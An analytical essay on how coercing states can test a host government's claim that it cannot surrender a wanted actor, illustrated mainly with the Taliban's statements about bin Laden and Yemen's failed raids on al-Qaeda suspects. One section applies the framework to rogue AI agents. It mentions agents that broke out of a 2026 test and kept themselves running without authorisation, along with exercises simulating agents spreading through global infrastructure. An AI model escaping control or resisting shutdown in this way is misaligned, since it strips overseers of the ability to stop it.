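# When a host state says it cannot surrender a wanted actor, from fugitives to rogue AI agents

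## What a host state claims when it says it cannot hand someone over

States often demand that another government hand over someone on its territory, such as a fugitive or the leader of an armed group. Some governments refuse outright. Others say they would comply but cannot, because they do not know where the person is, cannot reach him, or would fall from power if they gave him up. The state that made the demand must then decide whether to believe them, usually without clear knowledge of what is happening inside the country.

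In February 1999 the Taliban, the Islamist movement that then ruled most of Afghanistan, said that Osama bin Laden had "disappeared". They had been sheltering the al-Qaeda leader, whom the United States wanted for the bombing of two of its embassies in East Africa the previous August. *Prime suspect goes missing* (Burke, 1999) quotes a Western diplomat in Pakistan as saying that the Americans could hardly "smack them with a load of missiles" if the Taliban did not know where he was. The statement was useful to the Taliban whether or not it was true.

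The harbored actor is the person or group that outsiders want. The host state is the government, whether or not other governments recognise it, on whose territory the actor is or is said to be. The coercer is the state or international body that demands the actor's surrender and backs the demand with threats, penalties or inducements.

### Five steps, any of which can fail

A host state surrenders someone in several steps, and the dealings over bin Laden include a claim or a difficulty about each one. Many of these come from the declassified American cables in *The Taliban File Part IV* (Elias, 2004).

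1. Find the actor. In September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, a Taliban spokesman explained that officials had failed to deliver a clerical edict to bin Laden "because we could not find him", according to PBS's *Bin Laden is Missing* (2001).
2. Reach him. A host may know which valley a man is in and still have no way of getting troops there. In March 1997 a member of the Taliban's inner council promised American diplomats a ban on bin Laden's activities, but only if he was in "areas under our control". The Taliban did not control the whole country.
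3. Hold him. The host has to seize the actor and then keep him, against his own guards and against anyone who comes to free him. CBS News' *Bin Laden Still In Afghanistan* (1999) put bin Laden's escort at as many as 200 militiamen sworn to protect him.
4. Transfer him. A prisoner needs somewhere to go and, usually, a legal route there. The Taliban refused to hand bin Laden over on the ground that they had no extradition treaty with the United States and had seen no proof against him, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. The council member of 1997 had raised a more practical point: Saudi Arabia had already expelled bin Laden to Sudan, and Sudan had expelled him to Afghanistan, so where was he to go next?
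5. Stay in power afterwards. In October 1998 Wakil Ahmed, whom the American embassy described as the Taliban's foreign minister, told the US ambassador to Pakistan that Afghans would overthrow the Taliban if they gave bin Laden up.

A host state that says it cannot hand someone over is claiming that one of these steps fails. The judge has to begin by asking which one, because different evidence bears on each step. A government depends on its informers and police to find a man and on its soldiers to hold him. A missing treaty is a different kind of obstacle, since the two governments can write one, or the host can expel the man without one.

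A host that names the step that stops it also implies that it could complete the earlier ones. A government that says only that its people would overthrow it for handing the man over has more or less granted that it could find, seize and ship him, because otherwise it would hardly need to worry about being overthrown for it.

The Taliban's answers kept changing. In March 1997 they said they did not know where bin Laden was. In October 1998 they said they had moved him to Kandahar, their southern stronghold, "to keep a better watch on him", and that handing him over would anger the Afghan people. In November a low-level official told the Americans that he was "totally under control", but by February the Taliban said he had vanished. In the autumn of 1999 the press reported that they were citing the lack of an extradition treaty and of proof against him. In September 2001 they again said they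 could not find him.

Elias notes frequent contradictions in what the Taliban told American diplomats. Some of these could be innocent, since a man can be under guard in November and gone by February, and the officials who spoke differed in rank and in how well informed they were. But if we take the November assurance at face value, the Taliban could find, reach and hold the wanted man, so a surrender could fail only over transfer or political survival. A host that later goes back to saying "we cannot find him" owes an explanation of how it lost someone it had under total control.

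### Unable, unwilling or pretending

Inability, in the strict sense, means that the host would fail to deliver the actor even if its leaders tried. The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2018* describes Libya's Government of National Accord this way, calling it a "reliable and willing" partner that "lacks the capacity and reach" to project authority into many areas of the country, where branches of al-Qaeda and of the Islamic State had their havens. The Libyan government also cooperated in American airstrikes on those groups, which suggests that it was not secretly trying to protect them.

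In a case of political inability, the host has the means to deliver the actor, but its leaders expect to lose power if they do. Wakil Ahmed made this claim again in November 1998 to Alan Eastham, the second-ranking American diplomat in Pakistan. He said Afghans regarded bin Laden as a hero of the war against the Soviets and would reject the Taliban for expelling him. Eastham replied that the role of political leadership "is to shape public opinion" and that leaders should not decline to act because they think opinion is against them, according to CNN's account of the cable, reproduced in Outside the Beltway's *U.S and Taliban Negotiated over Bin Laden in 1998*.

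Eastham treated the Taliban's refusal as a choice, and in one sense he was right, because a government can hand someone over even if doing so brings it down. The coercer may not care whether the Taliban survive the surrender, but only a very large threat would outweigh, for them, the loss of everything they hold.

It is unclear whether the fear of an uprising was well founded. Two months before, the Taliban's envoy to the United Nations, Abdul Hakim Mujahid, had told an American official that very few Afghans wanted bin Laden in the country. He added that 80 per cent of Taliban officials opposed sheltering him, and that he stayed chiefly because of Mullah Omar, the movement's supreme leader. Elias says this plainly contradicts the talk of an uprising, but the two may be compatible. In other meetings the Taliban had attributed the danger to the Pashtun tribal code, which obliges a host to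 give refuge to those who seek it. Afghans who did not want bin Laden in the country could still have punished the Taliban for betraying a guest. This does not show that an uprising would have followed, and political inability as defined here does not require that it would. The leaders must expect an uprising, but they can be sincerely mistaken.

The simplest case is unwillingness, where the host could deliver the actor at a loss its leaders could bear but chooses not to. Unwillingness differs from political inability in how much the leaders stand to lose. Sometimes the host's own statements make that judgment unnecessary. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Taliban's ambassador in Pakistan, Abdul Salam Zaeef, told reporters the Taliban would not budge on bin Laden because he was a "faith issue". A host that says this has not claimed to be unable, so there is no such claim to check.

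Pretense is when a host says it cannot surrender someone but is actually unwilling to. The likeliest example is from September 2001. Four days after the Taliban spokesman said that officials could not find bin Laden to give him the clerics' message, Zaeef announced that bin Laden had received it. "We have not lost Osama," he said, "but he is out of sight of the people." King (2001), in *Taliban say bin Laden advised to leave Afghanistan voluntarily*, took this as the first clear sign since the attacks that the Taliban knew where he was or how to communicate with him. The episode shows that a host can stop claiming it cannot find someone within days, but it does not prove pretense, because officials could have made the same statements if a messenger had really searched for several days before reaching him.

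All of this assumes that the host government acts as a unit. In a divided state, one part of the government protects the actor, or knows where he is, while another part does not. Pakistan in the late 1990s roughly fits this pattern, although bin Laden was across the border in Afghanistan at the time. UPI (2004), covering the hearings of the commission on the September 11 attacks, reported that American officials agreed in 1999 to fund and train a Pakistani commando force to enter Afghanistan and seize him, despite grave doubts about Pakistan's intelligence services. The US government also had intelligence that a former head of those services, Hamid Gul, had warned the Taliban of the American missile strike of August 1998.

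Gul had left his post, and commission officials could not say whether the warning helped the strike to fail, so this is weak evidence about the Pakistani state itself. But in a divided state, a minister can honestly say he does not know where a wanted man is while a colonel in the same government does know, so the question of whether "the government" is lying has no single answer.

### Why the difference matters

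A large enough threat can persuade an unwilling host to surrender a wanted actor by making refusal worse for it than complying. But if the host has no police in the province where the actor is, its leaders may now want very badly to comply and still be unable to.

The 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, led Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili to ask why Israel would bombard Lebanon, a famously weak state, to make it restrain a famously strong group. *Triadic Coercion* (Pearlman and Atzili, 2018) studies the practice it is named after, in which one state uses or threatens force against another to make it stop attacks by a group on its soil. The preface reports that across seventy years of the Arab-Israeli conflict, only regimes with both cohesion and capacity were consistently able to decide to control armed groups and then do it. Military pressure on a weak regime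 was "bound to fail".

Northwestern University's *Northwestern author illuminates an evolving feature of the international security landscape* points out that this reverses the usual expectation that a state gets its way more easily against a weaker opponent. The two conditions also match the distinctions above fairly well. A regime without capacity is unable to comply, and one without cohesion is likely to be divided or afraid of its own supporters. The evidence is limited because it comes from one region and one coercing state, and because Israel was mostly demanding an end to attacks, which is a larger task than giving up one man.

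Political inability is hard to overcome by coercion, because pressure can make it worse. After the American missile strikes of August 1998, the Taliban hardened their position on extradition, and two of their religious leaders issued a ruling that required Muslims to protect bin Laden. Any Taliban leader who wanted to hand him over would now have had to defy that ruling as well as tribal custom. But the strikes also got Mullah Omar's attention. Two days later he telephoned the State Department, in his only known direct conversation with an American official, and asked for proof of bin Laden's guilt.

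The difference between being unable and being unwilling also matters for blame. An American study of the strikes, published by the National Security Archive, listed as a difficulty that the Taliban's poor control of Afghanistan "may mean that they shouldn't bear responsibility" for what others did from their soil. But under the disputed unwilling-or-unable test in the law on using force, a victim state may act on a host's territory whether the host is unwilling or unable to stop an armed group there. Ashley Deeks, in *Unwilling or Unable*, found almost no discussion of what the test requires.

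### Why it is hard to draw from outside

Hosts that cannot surrender someone and hosts that will not both say they cannot, and neither hands the person over. By Elias's count, American officials raised bin Laden with the Taliban thirty-three times before the September 11 attacks, thirty times under President Clinton and three under President Bush. Every attempt failed, as would have happened whether the Taliban could not deliver him or had never considered it.

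Even people with good access read the same conduct in opposite ways. RFE/RL (1999) reported that in the winter of 1998–99 American officials believed the Taliban knew where bin Laden was, and the Afghan opposition called his disappearance a ploy. Officials who spoke to CBS News also doubted the Taliban's claim but thought he was no longer directly under Taliban control, which would make the claim partly true. Milton Bearden, who had run the CIA's covert operations in Afghanistan in the 1980s, later told the Washington Post, in remarks that Dawn carried, that the Taliban had been saying "Do something to help us give him up" and Washington had not understood.

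Some evidence supports Bearden's reading. In the November 1998 meeting, Wakil Ahmed suggested that the United States might kill bin Laden or arrange for his assassination, as VOA also reported from the cables. He said the Taliban could do little to prevent it. Leaders who wanted to be rid of a guest but were afraid to be seen expelling him might well talk like that. But a hint from an aide is weak evidence of what the leaders wanted, and in the same conversation he urged the Americans not to bomb Afghanistan again. American diplomats concluded at the time that Mullah Omar appeared "strongly committed to bin Laden". If they were right, it did not matter whether the aide sincerely wanted bin Laden gone.

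In February 1999, Omar said both that he did not know where bin Laden was and that handing him over to anybody would have been a "black blemish" on the history of the Afghans. A host who is unwilling to surrender someone may also be unable to at a given time, so proving that Omar did not want to surrender bin Laden would not prove that he knew where to find him.

### The same steps for rogue AI agents

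*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a large language model inside software that lets it plan, act, observe the outcome and repeat. Rogue AI agents are AI systems that act and keep themselves running without the authorisation of any person or organisation responsible for them. Some researchers object to calling the agents that broke out of an OpenAI test in July 2026 "rogue" because, as one researcher put it in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, they "did exactly what they were trained to do". The definition here depends on authorisation, regardless of motive.

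Such agents have to run on computers located in some country, and other states can demand that its government stop them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises have already had a simulated US National Security Council respond to a global cyberattack by agents "proliferating throughout global digital infrastructure". A government that says it cannot stop agents on its territory is again saying that some step fails. It may be unable to find the machines, get access to them, hold the agents (halt every copy and keep it from restarting), or transfer what foreign investigators ask for. Or its leaders may not expect to stay in office after switching off computers on which their economy depends.

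## Checking a claim not to know where the person is

When a government says it does not know where a wanted man is, outsiders cannot directly inspect what it knows. They can compare the claim with what the government said before and afterwards, and ask who guards the man, whether messages reach him, and what the government had to gain on the day he vanished. In 1996, 1997, 1999 and 2001, the Taliban claimed not to know where bin Laden was, so we can test each of these checks several times.

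### Comparing one answer with the next

In September 1996 American diplomats asked Mullah Abdul Jalil, then the Taliban's deputy adviser on foreign affairs, where bin Laden was. According to a cable published by Long War Journal, Jalil replied that he did not know, but that bin Laden was not in Taliban-controlled areas and the Taliban would not give him refuge. The diplomats expressed no disbelief and commented that Jalil had "made all the right sounds concerning terrorism".

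Jalil may have been telling the truth. Bin Laden had returned to Afghanistan that year with the support of a local council in the eastern city of Jalalabad, which was not aligned with the Taliban. The Taliban took Jalalabad that September, so bin Laden could have come into their territory without moving. Three years later, the Taliban's information minister, Amir Khan Muttaqi, gave this history to the Voice of America, saying the Taliban had simply inherited bin Laden when they took the cities (Anger, 1999, *U-S - Afghan Attack Anniversary*).

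The Taliban's answer in March 1997 is harder to excuse. Mullah Ehsanullah Ehsan, a member of the inner council, said then that the Taliban did not know where bin Laden was. According to Elias's summary, Ehsan also suggested that bin Laden lacked the communications equipment to lead his followers in Saudi Arabia. Someone who did not know where bin Laden lived would not usually know what equipment he kept there.

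At another meeting that year, in Karachi, the Taliban official Hafizullah Safi said that bin Laden had been a good fighter for the faith and was staying in Taliban territory on the understanding that he would avoid terrorism against the West or Saudi Arabia. The American cable called this explanation "the standard line". Someone in the Taliban must have reached that understanding with bin Laden.

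Long War Journal takes the 1996 and 1997 cables as proof that the Taliban had always been duplicitous about al-Qaeda. The diplomats who wrote the Karachi cable were more cautious, and suspected that the envoys' communications with the leadership in Kandahar were "not that perfect". An envoy who hears from headquarters once a month can contradict his colleagues without lying. If two statements conflict, at least one is wrong or out of date, but the conflict does not show which one, or whether the person who made it knew that it was.

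Comparing answers can also expose a host that claims too much control. In November 1998 a Taliban representative, Syedur Rahman Haqqani, assured the Americans that bin Laden was totally under control, and the Taliban claimed to have cut him off from the media. According to a cable in the National Security Archive (2004) collection, by late December bin Laden had given two interviews since the American missile strikes of August, and had called in them for the killing of American, British and Israeli civilians. Haqqani said the Taliban had allowed bin Laden to speak so that he could renounce terrorism, but that he broke his promise to do so. If this was true, the Taliban had control and used it badly. If Haqqani made it up to cover an embarrassment, the Taliban had less control than they said, which makes a later claim to have lost bin Laden a little easier to believe.

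### February 1999: the guards and the timing

On 3 February 1999 Karl Inderfurth, the US assistant secretary of state for South Asia, met Jalil, by then deputy foreign minister, in Islamabad. Inderfurth told the Taliban that the United States would hold them responsible for anything bin Laden did. Taliban forces then took bin Laden from his compound in Kandahar to a remote site and seized his satellite communications, according to the Washington Post account that Dawn carried.

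Common Dreams (2010), drawing on a New York Times report, says that foreign ministry staff and bodyguards working for Taliban intelligence took over bin Laden's compound and removed the telephone. Mujahid, the Taliban's UN envoy, confirmed that the Taliban had given bin Laden ten bodyguards to "supervise him" and keep him from contacting foreigners.

At the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999) on 11 February, spokesman James Foley said the new restrictions fell "woefully short" of what was required. Reporters asked about South Asian press reports that Inderfurth had set a deadline for expelling bin Laden, with military action to follow. Foley would not discuss a private exchange, but said the secretary of state had just told the Senate that the United States would not hesitate to use force against terrorism where necessary. Two days later, the Taliban announced that bin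 Laden had disappeared.

Mullah Omar said the next day that he could not tell whether bin Laden was still in Afghanistan. On 17 February Mujahid met Inderfurth at the State Department and afterwards gave reporters a firmer account. The Irish Times' *Bin Laden gone, says Taliban* reported him as saying that bin Laden had chosen to leave on the Friday or Saturday, that he was no longer in the area the Taliban controlled, and that the Taliban did not know where he was.

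Like Jalil in 1996, Mujahid said he did not know where the man was but was certain he was not in the host's territory. Both claims can be true, since a host may watch someone cross a front line and then lose sight of him. But a host that rules out all of its own territory is claiming to watch it well, and will have trouble explaining itself if the man turns out to have been there.

#### Why American officials doubted it

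US officials gave almost no public grounds for doubting the Taliban's claim. At the U.S. Department of State's briefing on the day of Mujahid's visit, Foley said that the United States had no information on bin Laden's current whereabouts, and none that he had left Afghanistan. The officials who voiced their doubts to CBS News also said that "constant monitoring" had limited his ability to launch attacks, which implies that they had their own sources. According to the account Dawn carried, Inderfurth later said that the US government took such statements as an attempt by the Taliban to evade responsibility. That explains why the Taliban might lie, but a host with a motive to lie may still be telling the truth.

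The better evidence was secret at the time. A staff statement from the September 11 commission, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *United Arab Emirates and Osama bin Laden*, says that intelligence placed bin Laden in early February at a desert camp in Helmand, the province next to Kandahar. He apparently stayed for more than a week. The camp was beside a larger one that visitors from a Gulf state used for hunting. The US military prepared a strike but never launched it, and NZ Herald reports that policymakers feared killing an Emirati prince or other senior officials.

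This does not quite fit the story that Taliban forces removed bin Laden from his Kandahar compound after 3 February, because he should already have been in the desert by then. Both accounts put him in the Taliban's southern heartland within days of his supposed disappearance. Neither shows where he was on 13 February.

#### What the guards can tell an outsider

If ten men from the host's own intelligence service are guarding someone, their superiors can find him by asking them. The Taliban's claim not to know where bin Laden was could be true only if he had slipped away from his guards or they had stopped reporting. This was possible. CNN's *Bin Laden said to remain in Afghanistan* (1999) cited reports that he had escaped Taliban supervision after relations became strained, and an Arabic newspaper in London reported that Omar had snubbed him. He also had a far larger escort of his own, so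 ten Taliban guards could not have stopped him from leaving.

Guards are good evidence that the host knew where the man was while they were with him. They are much weaker evidence that it knew where he was in the days after he left them, and their presence is little evidence of whose side they would take if ordered to arrest him.

#### What the timing can tell

Bin Laden vanished ten days after an explicit American warning and two days after the State Department declined to rule out an attack. The Taliban had the most to gain at that moment from saying they had lost him. But such threats also give a wanted man a reason to hide, and he may hide even from his hosts if he suspects they might hand him over.

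The 9/11 Commission found that after the strikes of August 1998, bin Laden began changing where he slept frequently and unpredictably. On 20 December that year, the CIA had intelligence that he would spend the night in a house that was part of the governor's residence in Kandahar. President Clinton's advisers decided not to recommend a strike. They worried about civilian deaths and the source's reliability, and one CIA officer remembered hearing that the military was also concerned because several hours had passed since anyone had seen bin Laden. Later intelligence suggested that he had left before the missiles would have landed.

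The episode shows that even people trying hard to track bin Laden could lose him overnight, so a Taliban official who said on a given evening that he did not know where bin Laden was might well have been honest. But if bin Laden was sleeping at the governor's residence, he was not hiding from the governor. The 9/11 Commission also reports that Afghan tribesmen working for the CIA seemed to be reporting his location successfully in the autumn of 1998. If paid tribesmen could do that, a government based in the same city should have been able to find him again within weeks.

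The Taliban did not acknowledge his presence for almost five months. Dialogue Across Borders dates their refusal to extradite him to 10 July 1999. The Voice of America called this their first admission since February that he was in Afghanistan, in a report listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *July 1999 Intelligence News* (1999).

Meanwhile, the United States had not acted as if it believed the Taliban. On 29 May Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told ambassadors in three countries to ask their host governments to press the Taliban for extradition, according to a cable obtained by the National Security Archive (2021). On 6 July President Clinton imposed sanctions on the Taliban for letting al-Qaeda use their territory. The admission came four days later. Perhaps the Taliban dropped their denial because it had not protected them, but this is a guess.

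From then on, the Taliban spoke as if they knew where bin Laden was. In August, Muttaqi told Anger that the Taliban had limited bin Laden's ability to communicate with the outside world. In October, with United Nations sanctions approaching, they proposed that the Organization of Islamic Conferences or the UN might monitor him in Afghanistan, according to a State Department report released to the National Security Archive. On 29 October, the Afghan Islamic Press said that Omar had received a letter from bin Laden setting out two conditions for leaving, according to Anger's *Afghan / Bin Laden* (1999).

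A host can hardly offer monitors access to someone it cannot find. These statements are strong evidence that the Taliban knew where bin Laden was in the autumn of 1999, but weaker evidence that they knew the previous February, because a government can lose a man and then find him. The strongest reason to doubt the February claim is how long it lasted. The Taliban could easily have lost him for a week, but losing him for five months is much less plausible, since they had their headquarters in Kandahar and even the CIA's hired tribesmen were able to find him.

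### September 2001: whether a message can reach him

On 20 September 2001 a council of Afghan clerics decided that bin Laden should leave the country voluntarily, at a time of his choosing. Omar sent emissaries to tell him. On 23 September Zaeef, the Taliban's ambassador in Pakistan, said they had searched for two days "but he has not been traced".

Wagner (2001) collected the American replies in *Bin Laden is missing, says Taliban*. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said the administration did not believe the claim, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, called it "simply not credible". Neither gave grounds in these remarks. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, again argued from motive, suggesting that the Taliban might be looking for a way out of "this terrible box they're in".

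Wagner himself reported a better way to check the claim. Taliban leaders had said in the past that they could get information to bin Laden by radio, through Taliban security personnel who travelled with him. If those men were still with him, the Taliban had to explain why it needed emissaries and a search to deliver a message. One innocent explanation is that the men had turned off their radios because they expected an air attack. The 9/11 Commission found that al-Qaeda's leaders had once abandoned a means of communication almost immediately after a newspaper leak about it. But Zaeef did not say that the radios were off, at least in the remarks that Wagner quoted.

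When the Taliban said a few days later that the edict had reached bin Laden, Qudratullah Jamal, by then the information minister, was less definite than Zaeef. "We believe that by now he has found Osama," he said of the messenger, according to The Independent's *Bin Laden is handed a fatwa to leave*. Jamal was inferring this and did not claim to have heard back from the messenger. Powell was sure that bin Laden had got the message, "whether they found him or not".

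Powell meant his remark as a dismissal, but it shows a weakness in the check. The clerics' decision was world news that bin Laden could have heard on any radio, so his knowing about it would not have shown whether he was in contact with the Taliban. A more revealing test would be to give the host a private question for the missing man and ask for a reply that only he could write.

Even a good reply would show only that some chain of people leads to the man. Each courier may know only the next one, and the host's leaders may not know where the chain ends. Being able to write to him also doesn't mean being able to seize him. The coercer can learn very little from the lack of a reply, because a host that is pretending not to know where he is could withhold the letter.

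On 30 September Zaeef said that bin Laden was in Afghanistan, "under the control" of the Taliban, in a place known only to the security people responsible for his safety. He said the Taliban would not hand bin Laden over to anyone, although evidence of his guilt "might change things". HeraldNet's *Taliban: We hold bin Laden* lists Zaeef's earlier accounts from the preceding days: that the Taliban did not know where bin Laden was, that he might have fled the country, and that they could reach him by messenger but did not know exactly where he was.

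Rumsfeld replied that because the Taliban had claimed a few days earlier not to know where bin Laden was, he had "no reason to believe anything a Taliban representative would say". Tony Blair, the British prime minister, said the Taliban could give bin Laden up if they wanted to.

If Rumsfeld was right to disregard everything Taliban representatives said, then their claim that bin Laden was "under control" was no more credible than their earlier claim that he was "not traced", and Blair needed some other basis for his confidence. The later statement may deserve slightly more weight, because it removed an excuse for not surrendering him while American forces were assembling. But Western diplomats in Islamabad thought the Taliban were probably buying time. Zaeef was also inviting negotiations, which would have been hard to do without claiming to hold bin Laden.

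Zaeef's wording also suggests how he could have been honest all along. If the guards were the only people who knew where bin Laden was, Zaeef, as an ambassador in another country, could truthfully say that he did not know. But the Taliban as a government would still have known, because the guards worked for them. A leader who never asks the guards can deny knowledge without lying, but he could still find the man if he tried. It is therefore worth asking a host what it did to find out, especially whether its leaders ordered the people most likely to know to report to them.

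### Whether Afghans would have overthrown the Taliban

The Taliban's other main claim, from 1998 onwards, was that they would lose power if they handed over bin Laden. Questions about guards and messengers do not help test this claim, because it is about what would follow a surrender that never took place. The available evidence is what Taliban officials said about Afghan opinion at other times, and how their leaders behaved when they had a chance to be rid of him.

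In September 1998, Mujahid said that most Taliban officials opposed sheltering bin Laden, and named Mullah Mohammad Rabbani, the movement's deputy leader, as one of them. The Independent found other signs of discomfort around the time Saudi Arabia withdrew its diplomats. An influential cleric backed by several Taliban ministers called bin Laden's presence "a problem inherited from earlier regimes".

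By February 2001 the Taliban had raised their estimate of bin Laden's unpopularity. Wakil Ahmed, who had earlier warned of an uprising, wrote to ask Powell to reconsider the previous administration's policies. According to cables reported by Dawn, the Taliban claimed in the same approach that 80 to 90 per cent of Afghans disliked bin Laden and hinted that they might trade him for American recognition. One of their representatives told the Americans that "we wished your missiles had hit him".

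None of these figures came from a survey, and each suited the conversation it was used in. When the Americans demanded bin Laden's surrender, the Taliban said Afghans loved him too much to allow it, but when the Taliban wanted better relations with a new administration, they said almost everyone disliked him. Both statements are therefore poor evidence about Afghan opinion.

Taliban officials' public statements are not much more reliable as a guide to what they thought. Rabbani, the supposed opponent, told a news conference in Islamabad that the Taliban were not backing terrorism and reaffirmed their refusal to expel bin Laden (Ayaz Gul, Voice of America, 2000). At the end of 1999 the Taliban's council of ministers unanimously confirmed that the regime would stand by him. But the 9/11 Commission reports that Omar had executed at least one subordinate who opposed the policy, and ministers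 who knew this were likely to vote with Omar whatever they believed. The execution is also some evidence against the overthrow claim, since it suggests that Omar firmly controlled his own movement, though not necessarily the Pashtun tribes.

Offers to trade bin Laden are more informative than estimates of his popularity. In October 1998 a Pakistani official told the US ambassador that the Taliban wanted to be rid of bin Laden, and recommended that the United States buy him for a large sum. Leaders who were sure that surrendering him would end their rule would have little use for the money. But the official was not a member of the Taliban, and nobody tested the idea. Two State Department officials later suggested asking the Saudis to offer $250 million, but the 9/11 Commission wrote that the proposal "seems to have quietly died".

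Omar had once promised to expel bin Laden. The 9/11 Commission's *Diplomacy*, a section of its final report, describes how Prince Turki, the Saudi emissary, went back in September 1998 to ask whether the promise still held. Omar said no, and the two men shouted at each other. If the promise was sincere, Omar thought at the time that he could survive expelling bin Laden. The American strikes that August may have changed his mind by making bin Laden a popular cause. The promise may equally have been a way to put off the Saudis.

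In July 1999 two leading Arab militants in Afghanistan sent bin Laden an e-mail, which a Wall Street Journal reporter later found on an al-Qaeda laptop. It is the most telling document because it was not written for foreign officials. According to Inter Press Service, it described a "crisis" in bin Laden's relations with Omar and expressed fear that the Taliban might "kick them out". The militants had good reason to judge the danger correctly, and they evidently did not count on Afghan opinion to protect them. Still, telling a guest to leave is a smaller offence against the tribal code than delivering him to his enemies, so the Taliban might have survived expelling bin Laden but not surrendering him.

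The Taliban's leaders may also have feared that surrendering bin Laden would lead to defeat by the Northern Alliance, their main Afghan opponents. A State Department intelligence report of 1 October 2001, which the National Security Archive published, described their growing reliance on him for money and fighters in that war and estimated his foreign brigade at between 500 and 2,500 men. Losing these fighters could have endangered the regime even if no Afghan had objected to the surrender, but the Taliban could not comfortably give American diplomats this reason.

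The claim that Afghans would have risen up looks more like an additional reason for keeping bin Laden than the decisive one. The 9/11 Commission judged that his ties with the Taliban leadership were "deep and personal", and that outside pressure had no visible effect on Omar. Some Taliban leaders may still have sincerely feared an uprising. One test of such a fear is whether the host looks for a way to comply that its public would accept. The Taliban had clerics who could tell a guest to go without betraying him, but the clerics did so only in September 2001, more than three years after the embassy bombings, and even then they let bin Laden choose the date.

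## Checking a claim to lack the force to seize or hold him

A government may know where a wanted man is but say that it lacks the force to seize him, or that it caught him and he escaped. Outsiders have more evidence for checking these claims than for checking a claim not to know where he is, because a failed raid or a jailbreak leaves casualties, damage and witnesses. In Yemen, American officials had a decade of such failures to judge, beginning with a raid in December 2001.

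### The Marib raid

The United States wanted two men in Yemen. Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, known as Abu Ali, led al-Qaeda there, and Mohammed Hamdi al-Ahdal, known as Abu Assem, raised its money. Investigators suspected both of taking part in the bombing of the USS Cole, an American destroyer, in the port of Aden in October 2000. The bombing killed 17 sailors. President Ali Abdullah Saleh visited Washington in November 2001 and promised President Bush that he would act.

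In *High-Value Target*, a memoir of his time as US ambassador to Yemen, Hull (2011) describes what followed. Saleh told him that officials were negotiating the two men's surrender and that troops would go in if the talks failed within two days. Saleh also asked for body armour. The men were not hard to find. Al-Harithi was living comfortably in his own compound in Shabwah, near Marib, and al-Ahdal was in Husn al-Jallal, also near Marib.

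The troops set out after eight days. On 18 December they arrived in armoured personnel carriers, which made surprise impossible. At al-Harithi's compound they asked permission to search, received it and found nothing. Al-Ahdal was long gone by the time they reached Husn al-Jallal, where they were still negotiating a search when a Yemeni air force jet broke the sound barrier overhead. Heavily armed tribesmen opened fire and killed 19 officers and soldiers.

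Other accounts differ on how hard the army fought. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported the next day that tanks, helicopters and artillery had pounded mountain villages, and gave an early toll of eight soldiers and four tribesmen. Whitaker (2002), in *The US makes a mess*, reported that at least 18 soldiers and four tribesmen died. In all the accounts, the suspects escaped.

#### What the losses are worth as evidence

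Officials in Washington took the deaths as a sign of good faith. Hull writes that they gave more weight to Saleh's determination to act than to his forces' failure, and that "Yemeni blood had symbolically redeemed" his pledge. There is some logic to this, since a host that only wants to appear to be trying has little reason to lose 19 men fighting tribes it must go on living beside. Whitaker noted that Saleh had stayed in power for 24 years by avoiding such fights whenever he could.

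But Saleh did not choose to lose those soldiers. They died because a jet made a loud noise during a negotiation. If the pilot had flown higher, the army might have searched the place by agreement, found nothing and left without casualties, and Saleh's intentions would have been the same. His government did choose to talk to the wanted men first, leave them eight days, and send vehicles they could hear coming, and a government that wanted them to escape could have made the same choices.

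A government that cannot overrun the tribes on whose land it is operating also behaves this way. Hull was bitterly disappointed by the raid and had good reason to complain of bad faith, but he blamed acute distrust between the tribes and the government, and forces that "had failed, and failed badly". Whitaker mentions a rival theory, that Saleh was indebted to Islamists who had helped him win the 1994 civil war, but thought the state's weakness among the tribes mattered more. On this evidence, the government failed in Marib mostly because it was weak.

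Casualties are also easier to interpret if we know which troops the host sent. According to Dawn, special units led by Saleh's son went to support the army in Marib and Shabwah the day after the fight, when surprise was no longer possible. In 2003, after militants in the southern province of Abyan attacked an army medical team, Saleh kept his special forces at home, although the United States had spent heavily on training and equipping them. Hull says the government considered them "too precious" because their priority was to protect the regime. Interior Ministry troops went to Abyan instead and did well.

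A host that keeps its best soldiers around the presidential palace has the force, but its leaders believe they cannot spare it. This is closer to political inability than to a lack of means, and a coercer that counts only battlefield deaths will miss the difference.

A second failure in Marib, in the summer of 2009, is in one respect better evidence than the first, because the government played it down in the media. After a visit by General David Petraeus, the head of US Central Command, Saleh sent a nephew to counter al-Qaeda's influence in the province. Government forces mistakenly shelled a tribal house instead of an al-Qaeda safe house. In the fight that followed they lost several tanks and a number of men, and al-Qaeda ended up holding seven soldiers prisoner. Al-Qaeda contradicted the government's account with a video showing the captives. A host that takes losses for show needs the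 coercer to hear about them, so losses it tries to conceal are more convincing than losses it advertises. The government could still have hidden the losses from its own public while mentioning them privately to the Americans.

#### The drone strike and the arrest in Sanaa

For much of 2002 Yemeni officials kept trying to persuade al-Harithi to surrender. On 3 November a CIA drone fired a missile at his car in Marib, killing him and five other men. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Yemen* says the Americans allegedly traced him through a mobile phone they had linked to him. Hull quotes one account in which an American team worked with Yemeni intelligence officers on the search.

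The strike avoided the problems of the year before, because nobody had to drive an armoured column through tribal land or ask a sheikh's permission to look inside a house. The same man could be reached once these obstacles were gone, which suggests that they had been real.

Saleh's government also behaved as though it wanted al-Harithi dead but did not want to be seen helping. It announced that a gas canister had exploded in the car. Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy secretary of defense, then acknowledged the American role on CNN, and the opposition and the press attacked the government for cooperating. The government eventually said that al-Harithi had refused to surrender and that the Americans had taken part at Yemen's request.

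Saleh's help in killing al-Harithi in November 2002 is good evidence that Saleh was not protecting him by then. It is weaker evidence of what Saleh wanted in December 2001, because he may have changed his mind in between. In October 2002, al-Qaeda bombed the French oil tanker Limburg off the Yemeni coast, which hurt the country's oil trade and turned much of the public against the group.

Al-Ahdal's case allows a cleaner comparison. In 2003 he came to Sanaa, the capital, to get married, and gave himself up when security forces surrounded him. The same government had failed to capture him in Marib, so the difference was probably who controlled the territory. The comparison is not perfect, because American pressure had grown in the meantime. Hull had told Saleh of reports that al-Ahdal was in the city, at a meeting where the FBI director was also pressing Saleh hard.

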